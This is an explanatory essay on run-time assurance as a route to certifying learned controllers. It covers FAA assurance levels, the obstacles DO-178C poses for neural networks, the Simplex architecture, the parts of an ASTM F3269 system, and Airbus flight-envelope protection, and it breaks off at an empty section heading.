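# Run-time assurance in aviation as a precedent for certifying learned controllers

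## How aircraft and robots are certified, and why learned controllers do not fit

Run-time assurance is a way to keep a system safe while it uses a control function that nobody has shown to be safe in advance. A simple, thoroughly checked safety monitor tracks the system as it runs. If the system approaches an unsafe state, the monitor switches control from the unproven function to a recovery function, which engineers have checked just as thoroughly and which does something modest, such as levelling an aircraft's wings or stopping a robot arm. Control engineers developed the idea in the 1990s, and in 2017 the standards body ASTM International turned it into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269.

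Run-time assurance is an alternative to design-time assurance, the normal route, in which a developer follows a prescribed process of development and checking to show that a function is fit for its role before it is first used. For some software, developers cannot produce the evidence this process requires. Learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error rather than from rules a programmer wrote, are the case that now draws the most attention.

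### How civil aviation grades a function

The evidence an airliner function needs depends on what happens when it fails. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures into five classes by their effect on the aircraft and on people. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on the rule for transport aeroplanes, gives a probability for each class that the designer should not exceed.

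| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
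| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

The last row gives the target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s took the risk of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of the risk: 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The target therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and it rests on two round guesses. The FAA keeps the figure because the safety achieved in service with it has been acceptable, and warns that it is not an accident-rate goal. Under a second rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however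 low its estimated probability.

Numerical failure limits suit parts that wear out or break at a measurable rate. Software mistakes have no such rate, because they are in the code from the start and appear whenever the wrong input arrives. Flight testing can't practically show that software meets the limit either. Assuming a constant failure rate, a test would have to run for about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure to support a claim of no more than one per billion hours at 95% confidence (because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years, and a change to the software would put the result in doubt.

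The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems, but calls it impossible or impractical for systems that perform complex functions or interlock with others. Developers of those systems may instead follow a disciplined process for finding and removing errors in requirements, design and implementation. The development assurance level, shown in the last column of the table, sets how rigorous that process must be, based on the severity of the possible failure. A seat-back screen is level E, while a controller that moves an airliner's elevators on its own authority, with nothing to catch its mistakes, would be level A.

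Four industry documents describe the process. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the aircraft and its systems as a whole. ARP4761A covers the safety analysis, including fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. DO-178C covers software, and DO-254 covers electronic hardware. A developer assigns a level to each function and then to each item of software or hardware that performs it. Under the FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), the developer proposes and justifies both levels in a certification plan that the agency must agree to.

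### Where a neural network falls short

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on stored numbers called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data or earn a high score. The program that runs the network can be short and ordinary, but a reviewer could not learn what the network will do by reading it, because the behaviour depends on the weights.

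Under DO-178C, an inspector should be able to trace each requirement to its code and tests, and trace the code and tests back to the requirement. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) went through the standard's objectives for a network that is trained in advance and then frozen. They argue that nobody can in practice map the weights to the particular functions the network performs, so a developer cannot meet the traceability objectives. Suppose a requirement forbids the controller to raise the nose above a given angle. An engineer can point to the line of ordinary code that enforces this limit, but in a network the limit, if the network respects it at all, is spread over thousands of weights that also affect everything else the network does.

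Code coverage measures also fit neural networks poorly. DO-178C requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, since an untested branch may contain an unintended function. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) shows that the difficulty of meeting this requirement depends on the activation function, the formula each neuron applies to its input. With a smooth function such as the arctangent, the code has no branches and one test is enough. With the common ReLU function, which outputs zero for any negative input, every neuron contains an if-then-else, and the number of branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons, making the requirement close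 to intractable. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single random input reached 100% code coverage.

Testing every combination of inputs is not feasible. The network that Cheng and colleagues studied, which predicts a car's motion on a highway, takes 84 inputs. Testing ten values of each would require 10⁸⁴ tests, and a controller that works from camera images has many thousands of inputs.

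Dmitriev and colleagues propose a way to certify learned functions whose failure would have only minor consequences (level D). They place the training outside the software process and give the finished network to the software team as if it were a very detailed requirement. Level D has no objectives for requirements that detailed, so the lack of traceability is no longer an obstacle. The reasoning seems sound, but it depends on the stakes being low. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) attempts level C with a network that recognises airport signs. The traceability problem returns at that level, and the analysis leaves out structural coverage because the usual metrics do not represent what a network does. A controller whose failure could kill people would have to meet level B or A, where the objectives are stricter still.

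Mathematical proof looks like a better substitute for coverage, and Cheng and colleagues recommend it. They trained several versions of their highway network on the same data and tried to find the largest sideways speed each could ever suggest toward an occupied lane. Some versions kept the safety property and others did not, which is a reason to distrust training as evidence. The search took 5.4 seconds for four layers of 10 neurons and about 3.7 hours for four layers of 50. It timed out for four layers of 60, though they could prove in about three hours that the speed never exceeds 3 metres per second. Proof tools have become much faster since 2017, but Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, judged that the complexity of neural controllers often rules out rigorous guarantees. A proof also needs a property that someone can write down, which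 is possible for "never steer into an occupied lane" but not for "pack this box without hurting anyone", at least in terms of pixels and joint angles.

Standards bodies and regulators have noticed the gap and are working on new guidance. SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviews whether the existing standards suit machine learning. Europe's regulator is moving toward domain-specific requirements, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

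### The same logic in machinery

Machine builders reason in much the same way but use different terms. A safety function is one whose failure raises the risk to people, such as monitoring an arm's speed or cutting its power when somebody opens a gate. The international standard ISO 13849-1 grades how reliably a safety function must work, using performance levels from a to e. The designer picks the level based on how badly a person could be hurt, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Level e is the strictest, the reverse of aviation's lettering.

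| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

Level d allows up to one dangerous failure in a million hours, a thousand times the rate in aviation's billion-hour target, but the two figures measure different events. The machinery figure covers failures that leave the protection unable to do its job, which harm a worker only if he needs the protection before anyone notices. Aviation's figure covers the catastrophe itself, which endangers a planeload of people rather than the single worker usually at risk from a machine. As in aviation, a good failure rate is not enough, because the standard also sets conditions on the circuit's structure, its ability to detect its own faults and the way developers write safety software. A neural network that carried out the safety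 function itself would therefore run into much the same trouble as one at a high software level in an aircraft.

When a safety function detects danger to a person, it usually commands a protective stop. The robot halts but keeps its place in the task, so work can resume once the person has moved away. An emergency stop is a separate function that a person triggers by pressing a button.

The running example is a six-axis arm, an ordinary industrial robot with six motorised joints, which packs goods into boxes at a bench. A worker stands beside it with no fence between them, feeds it goods and sometimes reaches into the same space. A learned policy controls the arm, using a neural network that takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs the next small movement many times a second. Its developers trained it first on recordings of people packing and then by trial and error. A conventional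 safety controller around the policy monitors the arm's speed and its distance from the worker and can command a protective stop. In this example, the manufacturer built these safety functions to performance level d, the default for robots in the 2011 edition of the robot safety standard, ISO 10218.

Nobody has graded the policy, and machinery practice has never required a grade for the program that tells a robot what to do. A factory may rewrite that program every week, because the safety functions around it are supposed to work whatever the program does. In this respect the packing arm roughly resembles an aircraft with run-time assurance. But limits on speed and distance don't account for what the gripper is holding, so the policy could swing an open box cutter past the worker's face at a permitted speed.

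### A simple controller guarding a complex one

The idea of using a simple controller to guard a more sophisticated one did not begin with neural networks. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) wanted to upgrade a factory's control software without stopping the process it controls. They demonstrated their approach on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard step in making semiconductors.

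In its basic form, the Simplex architecture keeps a trusted controller alongside the new one. The set S contains every state from which the trusted controller can keep the plant within its limits from then on. At every control cycle, decision logic checks whether the new controller's command would leave the plant inside S. If it would, the command goes through; otherwise, the trusted controller takes over while the plant is still in S. The safety argument relies only on S, the decision logic and the trusted controller, and requires no assumptions about the new controller. For the packing arm, the trusted controller is the stop, and S contains every combination of position and speed from which the arm can halt before it reaches the worker.

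Lui Sha, one of the 1998 group, summarized the idea in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity" and presented it in an aerospace setting. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex more broadly, as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. Engineers were meanwhile applying it in industry. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009) starts from the observation that formally verifying all of a machine's control software is often impractical.

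The weakness of this approach is that the trusted controller's model of the plant may be wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software failures well but may not work after a physical failure, because the failure can change how the plant responds. If the packing arm's brakes have worn, the arm stops later than S assumes, and the logic hands over control too late.

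The name "run time assurance" came from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. This history follows *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues. Clark and others at the laboratory applied the term to this framework in 2013, in a study that surveyed ways to compute the boundary between safe and unsafe states and distinguished the calculations to do at design time from those to do in flight. In 2015, Schierman and others studied guards at several levels at once: the inner control loop, guidance, flight management and fleet mission planning. They allowed for more than one recovery function, considered how to fit a guard to an existing aircraft, and drafted a safety argument for developers to present to certifiers. By then the method had grown from a technique for upgrading factory software into a possible certification strategy.

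Run-time assurance appeals to certifiers because it limits the verification work. Hobbs and colleagues explain that verifying the guard gets no harder as the guarded controller grows more complex, and that the developer need not repeat the work after changing that controller. This saves a lot of work for developers who retrain a policy every month. But Hobbs and colleagues also present run-time assurance as a way to add confidence, not as a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller to begin with. Hook and others made a related point in 2016, in work on cheap off-the-shelf autopilots for small aeroplanes. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the key insight of that work was that the guarded function need not be a complete black box, so a developer can claim partial credit for assurance work already done on it.

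## The parts of a run-time assurance system under ASTM F3269

The current edition of F3269 is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), from 2021. It describes the parts of a system, the connections between them and the requirements each part must meet. Designers choose which algorithm the monitor uses and which manoeuvre the recovery function performs.

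The standard calls the untrusted function a "complex function", which is a little misleading because a simple function can qualify. The term covers any software or hardware that has not gone through the accepted aviation development processes. A neural network is an obvious example, but the term also covers a car part with a long service record whose supplier won't release the source code.

The complex function and the parts that guard it make up the run-time assurance (RTA) system, which sits inside a "larger system". The designer defines the larger system in cooperation with the certification authority. It may be the whole aircraft or only its propulsion, according to Nagarajan and colleagues, several of whom worked on the standard's 2021 edition. They add that the complex function need not be a controller and could instead be an algorithm that merges sensor readings.

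### One control cycle

Suppose a learned controller flies a cargo drone that must stay inside a permitted area. The drone's computers repeat the same sequence many times a second.

The RTA system receives measurements from outside equipment. Some of this equipment, such as a cheap satellite receiver, lacks the required evidence. The input manager checks the measurements, for instance by testing whether each new position fits the drone's speed and heading. It passes the results to the monitor and the recovery function, along with figures for their accuracy and delay. These two components may not use unchecked data, but the learned controller may use any data its developers choose, including raw camera images.

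The learned controller then computes its next command and sends it straight to the switch. If the monitor inspects commands, it receives a second copy through the input manager. The working group was still debating this route when Nagarajan and colleagues described the draft. One danger is that the input manager, which can trim an out-of-range measurement to a permitted value, might do the same to a command. The monitor would then approve a harmless copy while the extreme original went to the flight controls. The published edition therefore allows checks on the command only if they preserve the command's behaviour.

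Next, the monitor compares what it observes with the trigger threshold. The designer may have it watch the complex function's commands, the output of the switch, the behaviour of the larger system, or some combination. A monitor that watches commands can block a bad command before the aircraft responds to it, but only if engineers can state which commands are bad in a given situation. That is difficult when the controller works from camera images. A monitor that watches the aircraft needs no information about the controller. In the drone's case, it compares position and velocity with the edge of the permitted area. The packing arm's safety controller also watches the machine rather than the policy's commands.

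The monitor sends a single selection to the switch, which connects the chosen source to the flight controls. The monitor selects the learned controller while the drone stays within the trigger threshold. If the drone crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function, which might turn the drone back toward the middle of the area. The recovery function must have its output ready at that moment, so it has to run alongside the learned controller or start almost instantly. The learned controller can take over again once the drone is back within the threshold. If the drone crosses the predefined bounds, the RTA system has failed.

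Only the monitor can set which source the switch uses, so a faulty complex function cannot put itself back in control. The switch must pass on commands from exactly one source at all times, which prevents both gaps with no command and conflicting rudder commands from two controllers.

### Requirements and recommendations

In F3269, "shall" marks something a designer must do to claim compliance, "should" marks a recommendation and "may" marks an option. The 2021 edition has 32 numbered requirements, six of them for the input manager. The table gives the main requirements for the whole system and for the parts other than the input manager.

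| Applies to | Number | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | RTAS-001 | Develop the certified parts to the necessary assurance level |
| | RTAS-003 | Measure and allow for every delay, from sensor input to completed recovery |
| | RTAS-004 | Prevent harmful jolts when the switch changes source |
| | RTAS-005, 006 | Work out the system's coverage and use the system only within it |
| | RTAS-007, 008 | Set the bounds, and a trigger threshold that keeps the system inside them |
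| | RTAS-009 | Detect and handle failures of the certified parts themselves |
| Safety monitor | SM-002 | Give the switch exactly one selection at any time |
| | SM-004 | Detect behaviour that will take the larger system out of its safe state |
| | SM-006 | Support changes from complex function to recovery, between recoveries, and back |
| | SM-007 | Rank the recovery functions if there are several |
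| Switch | RS-001 | Accept selections only from the monitor |
| | RS-002, 003 | Pass on the selected source, and always exactly one |
| Recovery function | RF-001 | Use only checked data from the input manager |
| | RF-002 | Have an output available at the time of selection |
| | RF-005 | Keep the output within the predefined bounds |

SM-004 looks like the hardest of these to meet because it requires a prediction. In practice, the difficulty depends on how the designer sets the bounds that define the safe state. If the packing arm's bounds cover only speed and distance, its existing safety controller meets the requirement. If they also forbid a blade near the worker's face, nothing in the safety system can detect the danger, and the arm fails the requirement. F3269 doesn't list the hazards that the bounds must cover, so the quality of the whole arrangement depends on the safety assessment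 done beforehand.

The standard only recommends that assessment, but a designer can hardly skip it because the scope clause requires the certified parts to meet the assurance level the assessment sets. Designers can more easily neglect other recommendations, such as choosing a threshold with an acceptable rate of false alarms, adding safety margins, and preventing "chattering", which means frequent switching between the complex function and a recovery. A drone that needlessly broke off its route every few minutes could, in principle, still meet every mandatory ("shall") requirement in the standard.

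Under RF-003, the recovery function "should" inform the monitor when it cannot provide an output. The standard's definition of "should" makes this optional, even though RF-003 is in the numbered list. On an aircraft with two recovery functions, a monitor without this information could select the broken one. RTAS-009 probably closes the gap because it requires the designer to detect failures of the certified parts, so the "should" in RF-003 may be a mistake.

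### When monitors disagree

A drone may need one monitor for terrain, another for the edge of its permitted area and another for nearby aircraft. F3269 treats these as subfunctions of a single safety monitor, and they can use different methods and sensors. Designers can assign several monitors to the same hazard and have them vote, which protects against an error in any one of them.

Monitors for different hazards can recommend conflicting maneuvers. For example, the terrain monitor may recommend a climb while the traffic monitor recommends a descent. The switch can take only one selection, so a design with more than one monitor must include an arbitrator, a part of the safety monitor that evaluates the recommendations and picks a recovery function. F3269 mentions choosing the recovery with the lowest-risk outcome as one possible rule but does not require it.

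Nagarajan and colleagues report that the working group put arbitration inside the monitor, though they accept that other designers may prefer the switch. They also call for more research on arbitration, which seems unfinished. A fixed ranking that always puts terrain first is wrong when another aircraft is five seconds away and the ground is thirty. To rank by risk instead, the arbitrator has to estimate how badly each option would turn out at that moment, which complicates a part that engineers are supposed to be able to check thoroughly. Skoog, Hook and Ryan proposed a first risk-based scheme in 2020, and Nagarajan and colleagues credit earlier work of this kind with shaping the requirements for multiple monitors.

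The packing arm avoids the difficulty for now because all its monitors signal for the same protective stop, so the arbitrator can stop the arm whenever any of them does. If the manufacturer added a second recovery, such as backing away from the worker, someone would have to decide when each takes priority.

### The assurance level of the certified parts

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that an applicant using RTA must first determine the development assurance level that the complex function's job would demand, then develop the parts that guard the function to that level. If a learned controller does a job that calls for level A, the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function must all reach level A, but the controller itself needs no level. The safety argument relies on the guarding parts alone, so they must be as trustworthy as a certified controller would have been.

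The rule saves work only if the guard is much simpler than the function it guards. That is probably true of a monitor that compares a position with a boundary, but it may not be true of some recovery functions. Nagarajan and colleagues allow a recovery function to perform less well than the complex function, but require it to work safely everywhere the complex function operates. If the drone flies over a city and can only recover by landing, the recovery function has to find a clear place to land, using checked data, at the same assurance level. A developer could then have to certify a function nearly as difficult as the one RTA was meant to spare them from certifying.

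Operating in safer places can lower the level of assurance an RTA system needs. One of the examples in the 2021 edition comes from ALAADy, a German Aerospace Center study of low-altitude cargo delivery. Its aircraft flies over unpopulated land, which keeps the risk low, and the RTA system ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area. European rules for such operations scale the requirements to the mission, so they can be less strict for an RTA system like ALAADy's than for one on an aircraft flying over a city.

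Certified parts also take up space and power. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) proposes a level B monitor on separate, redundant hardware, with level C for the core flight software and level D for the software that coordinates the swarm. The extra weight and power draw restrict the design to drones above about 10 kilograms. A smaller drone could perhaps use a lighter arrangement, but its developers would need another way to show that a fault in the complex function can't corrupt the monitor.

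### Updating the complex function

According to F3269's list of benefits, this effort lets developers upgrade the complex function after the initial certification with as little change to the approval as possible. Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as a goal of the new edition. However, no numbered requirement specifies which upgrades qualify, and an aviation authority would have to agree to any such arrangement.

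The case for run-time assurance is good as long as the safety argument for the guard assumes nothing about the complex function. That independence can be lost without anyone noticing. For example, an engineer might assume that the controller never turns the drone faster than a certain rate, and set the trigger threshold so that the recovery function always takes over from a manageable state. If a retrained controller turned faster, the threshold would be wrong even though the monitor hadn't changed. An upgrade might also lead operators to fly in conditions the guard doesn't cover, which the standard forbids.

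A real guard will occasionally fail, so safety also depends on how often the guard has to act. Suppose the complex function misbehaves dangerously once in 100 flight hours, and the guard fails in one of every 100,000 such cases. The rate of dangerous outcomes is then 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, the FAA's limit for a hazardous failure. If an upgrade makes the function misbehave once an hour, the rate rises a hundredfold to 10⁻⁵, which is acceptable only for a major failure, even though the guard has not changed. These numbers are invented, and software faults have no true failure rate.

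This is a practical reason for F3269's warning that a designer should not use RTA as a substitute for good design of the complex function. The standard also recommends suitable design, testing and validation so that the complex function does its intended job. Both are recommendations, so a developer could ignore them and still claim compliance.

In ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), repeated recoveries during a single mission could count as a sign that the complex function was performing improperly. The 2021 edition dropped that sentence and now recommends that the designer specify an acceptable false alarm rate. That rate covers only unneeded recoveries, so it can stay low even when a bad controller causes many needed ones. For a robot maker who retrains a policy often, counting protective stops per shift would be an easy way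 to check each new version, and the 2017 wording is the better model for it.

### Human pilots and a learning autopilot

ASTM wrote F3269 for drones, and the method can be used on drones of any size or class. The 2021 edition may also apply to some aspects of crewed aircraft and to aviation ground systems. It does not cover hardware and software integration, which developers have to handle separately, and ASTM cautions that the architecture may not suit some uses.

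A human can be either the complex function or the recovery function. In the appendix on ground collision avoidance, the pilot is the complex function, because a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or lose consciousness. Suresh Kannan, one of the engineers who contributed examples, has flown an experimental aircraft for two decades whose controller uses a neural network to learn how the real aircraft differs from its model. A safety pilot serves as the recovery function, standing by to take over if the aircraft behaves badly. Nagarajan and colleagues note that flight-test programmes for autonomous vehicles commonly work this way.

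A human recovery function does not seem to meet the numbered requirements to the letter. A safety pilot watching from the ground uses his own eyes rather than data from the input manager, and nobody can guarantee that his response will be available at the instant of selection. An authority may accept these shortfalls for test flights over an empty field. On routine flights beyond his sight, the pilot would depend on a radio link and the data the aircraft sends him.

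The appendix most relevant to learned controllers, contributed by FAA software specialist Mike Vukas, describes a machine-learning autopilot for a crewed aircraft. The autopilot keeps learning in flight, unlike the frozen networks that Dmitriev and colleagues considered. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the RTA system hands control to a certified recovery function. The pilot is a second backup and can take over by disengaging the autopilot or moving the yoke.

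An autopilot that learns in flight keeps changing after an authority has examined it on the ground, so every flight is in effect an unreviewed update. RTA can handle this in principle, provided that the monitor and recovery function remain valid for every version of the autopilot that learning might produce.

Vukas's example is a design that Nagarajan and colleagues present without test results. Its inclusion in an appendix does not commit ASTM or the FAA to anything, because the appendices are not mandatory and an FAA employee's contribution is not an FAA approval. The design also relies on a trained pilot with a hand near the controls. A drone has nobody on board, and the worker beside the packing arm is the person the system is meant to protect. He could press the emergency stop if the arm behaved strangely, but he would be unlikely to reach it in time if the arm were already swinging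 at him.

F3269 also covers only a single aircraft. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework* argues that this is a gap, because a drone under F3269 has no way to send the reason for a switch to the drones around it. When a drone flies alone, it can land or loiter and the reason can be reported later. In a swarm, the other drones may need to redistribute its work at once, so the proposed design has each monitor send data about its drone's health to the group. The same objection would apply to a row of packing arms sharing a conveyor.

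### Editions, authorship and legal standing

ASTM's Committee F38 on unmanned aircraft produced both editions. A working group led by Stephen Cook wrote the first, which ASTM published in September 2017. A second group, led by George Wilber of Boeing, wrote the revision with contributors from the FAA, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the German Aerospace Center, universities and manufacturers. The committee had to approve the text by ballot. The group aimed to give more guidance on monitors, add use cases, contrast RTA with other architectures and write requirements in terms of performance, so that designers could meet them in different ways. ASTM approved the revision in July 2021 and published it that November.

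F3269 grew from 9 pages to 21 between the two editions, and ASTM's official comparison, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), shows the changes. The 2017 edition defined a complex function as software whose effect on the aircraft was difficult to predict. The revised definition is based on the lack of accepted assurance evidence and includes hardware. The monitor, which previously tracked only the state of the aircraft, can now also track the complex function's commands. The revision also removed a diagram of response times and defined coverage as the conditions in which both a working monitor and a working recovery function exist.

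The 2021 edition appears to be current. ASTM (2026) included it in the May 2026 contents of its volume of aircraft standards. In March 2026, the committee's list of active documents, ASTM's *Subcommittee F38.01 on Airworthiness*, showed no proposed revision to it, although it showed one for eight of the 17 standards listed. A revision could have started since then.

F3269 is legally voluntary, since ASTM is a private standards body. The word "shall" binds only a developer who claims to follow the standard or has promised to in a contract or certification plan. ASTM calls it a "practice", meaning a set of instructions for doing something, rather than a "specification", which sets requirements for a product. To comply, the developer turns it into requirements for the particular aircraft, writes them into the specification of the larger system, and verifies that the aircraft meets them. Two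 drones can both comply and have very different guards, so a buyer learns little from a claim of compliance without seeing that system's specification.

A voluntary standard gains regulatory weight when an authority accepts it as a means of compliance, a recognised way to show that a design meets the law. The FAA (2024) announces such decisions for small aeroplanes in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports that the agency accepted another ASTM document, F3264-25, for 65 sections of its rules for small aeroplanes, though manufacturers may still propose other methods. In an earlier notice, the FAA (2025) told applicants to read "shall" in accepted standards as "must".

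The 2017 edition of F3269 stated that the practice was expected to become "an acceptable, but not the only, means of compliance" for drones, but the group that revised it removed the sentence. The more cautious 2021 text states that the practice is anticipated to provide a way to accept functions that have been difficult to certify, and that no accepted formal guidance existed at the time for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. The FAA's 2025 notice for small aeroplanes points to a further obstacle, because the agency intended the methods it accepted there for traditional aeroplanes. A novel design needs its own evaluation and possibly modified methods, and an aircraft flown by a learned controller would surely count as novel.

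## Flight-envelope protection in fly-by-wire aircraft

Airliners have carried software that can override a pilot's commands since the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988. This software, called flight-envelope protection, keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed, angle of attack, load and attitude. It is the obvious precedent for putting a certified guard around a controller nobody fully trusts, but it supports only part of the case for doing so.

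### From the stick to the control surfaces

On an older airliner, rods, cables and pulleys carry the pilot's movements to the actuators that move the surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which command the actuators. This does not have to change how the aircraft flies. Concorde's electrical system, for example, moved the surfaces in proportion to the stick's movement, with some stabilising terms added.

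The A320 changed what the pilot's stick commands. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) explains that pulling or pushing the sidestick demands a load factor, which is the lift on the aircraft divided by its weight and equals 1 g in level flight. If the pilot pulls back a little and the computers read this as a demand for 1.3 g, they move the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose, until the measured load factor matches, and the flight path curves upward. When the pilot lets go, the demand returns to 1 g, and the computers trim the aircraft to hold the new climb until the next command. Moving the stick sideways demands a rate of roll.

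Briere and colleagues compare the flight-control software to the inner loop of an autopilot and the pilot to the outer loop, which sets the objectives. When the aircraft's autopilot is on, it sends its orders to the same flight-control computers, so the software already takes commands from a machine as well as a person.

Protection is much easier to build on such a system because the computers receive a demand in the same units as the limit, so they can limit a demand for 3 g to 2.5 g. With cables and pulleys, the pilot sets an elevator angle, and the resulting load depends on speed, weight and balance.

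### The limits in normal law

A control law is the set of formulas that turns demands and measurements into control-surface movements. Airbus calls the full version, with every protection working, normal law.

| Quantity | Limit | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | +2.5 g and −1 g | A320 |
| Pitch attitude | 30° nose up, 15° nose down | A320 and A380 |
| Bank angle | 65° or 67° | A320 and A380 respectively |
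| Speed | 6 knots above the maximum operating speed | A320 |
| Angle of attack | Below the angle at which the wing stalls | A320 and A380 |

The A320 figures come from a diagram by Briere and colleagues, and the A380 figures from the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006) for that aircraft. The bank limit follows fairly closely from the load limit. An aircraft in a level turn at bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ, because only the vertical part of its lift holds it up. At the load limit of 2.5, this gives φ ≈ 66°, so a pilot who banked much further could not hold altitude without exceeding the limit.

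On the A380, bank protection starts well before the limit. Up to 33°, the aircraft keeps its bank angle when the pilot releases the stick. Beyond 33°, it tends to roll back unless the pilot holds the stick over. Above the maximum operating speed, full stick gives no more than 45° of bank.

Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. Lift grows with it up to a critical value, beyond which the wing stalls and loses lift. If an A380 pilot holds the stick fully back, the computers hold the angle of attack just below the critical value. A separate function, alpha-floor, increases engine thrust when the angle passes a set value. Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) lists wind shear, gusts and abrupt manoeuvres among the conditions in which the stall protection works.

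Airbus (2023) tells pilots who suddenly need the best manoeuvrability, for example after a ground-proximity warning, to pull the stick fully back "without any limitation", because the flight-envelope protection is designed to prevent a stall. On an unprotected aircraft, pulling fully back could cause a stall, so the pilot has to feel for the limit while the ground approaches. The protection restricts the pilot, but it also improves safety by letting an airliner use nearly all the lift its wing can give.

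Protection also makes the aircraft lighter. Designers must show that an airliner is free of flutter, a destructive vibration, up to a design dive speed well above its normal maximum. According to Airbus (2023), high-speed protection allows a smaller gap between the normal maximum and dive speeds, which reduces design loads and saves significant weight. Because the airframe is designed on the assumption that the software works, regulators had to decide how reliable the software must be.

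### Limits that the pilot can push through

Boeing chose a different approach for its fly-by-wire airliners, starting with the 777. The computers warn the pilot and resist, but the pilot can override them. When a 777 banks past about 35°, the control wheel pushes back toward level, but the pilot can keep rolling by pushing harder. Near the stall, the pilot has to pull with increasing force and the computers prevent trimming that force away, but the pilot can still stall the aircraft.

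The case for a soft limit rests on rare emergencies in which damaging the airframe is better than crashing. On a conventional airliner, a pilot can often pull more than the design load, and the FAA noted that some pilots had become used to having that reserve for recovering from an upset or avoiding a collision. Airbus responded with its own research, which found that pilots rarely if ever use the reserve to avoid collisions. It also argued that its other protections would have prevented most, if not all, of the recorded upsets in which pilots exceeded the limit load. Airbus had already chosen hard limits, so it was not a neutral judge, but its second point seems strong because preventing an upset removes the need for a reserve to recover from it.

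The FAA's A380 conditions don't require a limit on g-load, but they do require that the pilot can reach at least 2.5 g, or 2 g with flaps or slats extended. If a manufacturer sets a limit beyond the structural design load, the FAA asks for a strong and obvious resistance in the controls to deter the pilot from exceeding that load.

Only Airbus's hard limits carry over to a learned controller. A soft limit works because a pilot who feels resistance can judge whether the emergency justifies overriding it. Engineers could feed the resistance to a neural network as another input, but they could not rely on the network to yield at the right times.

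### Command and monitor computers

Software that can overrule a pilot could also crash the aircraft by itself, for example by driving the elevators fully down. Airbus therefore divides each flight-control computer into two channels with separate processors, memories and power supplies. The command channel calculates the surface movement, and the monitor channel calculates it independently. If the results differ by more than a set threshold for long enough, either channel can disconnect the computer from the outside, and the computer with the next highest priority takes over.

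Tight settings for the threshold and the delay disconnect healthy computers over small sensor errors, while loose settings leave real faults undetected. Engineers must therefore show that the aircraft can tolerate any error too small or too brief to detect.

Two identical channels would contain the same programming error and agree on the wrong output. Airbus therefore wrote different software for each channel and used two types of computer. The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs), built by different teams using different microprocessors. This requires four software packages instead of one. The aircraft can fly safely with only one of the five computers working.

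On one A320 flight, an air-conditioning failure overheated the computers and both ELACs stopped working. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris cite this incident in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* as evidence that the second type of computer was worth having. They also explain that the A340-600 carries four computers for pitch control, although three would meet the safety objectives, so that an airline can take off with one out of order.

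The monitor channel checks that the computer is calculating what its specification requires, whereas F3269's safety monitor checks whether the outcome is safe. Both channels could agree on a command that flies the aircraft into a hill. A neural network copied into two channels would pass the Airbus check even when its decision was bad, because both copies would make the same decision. A learned packing policy therefore needs a limit on what the arm does, and a second computer running the same policy would add little protection.

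### Losing the protections

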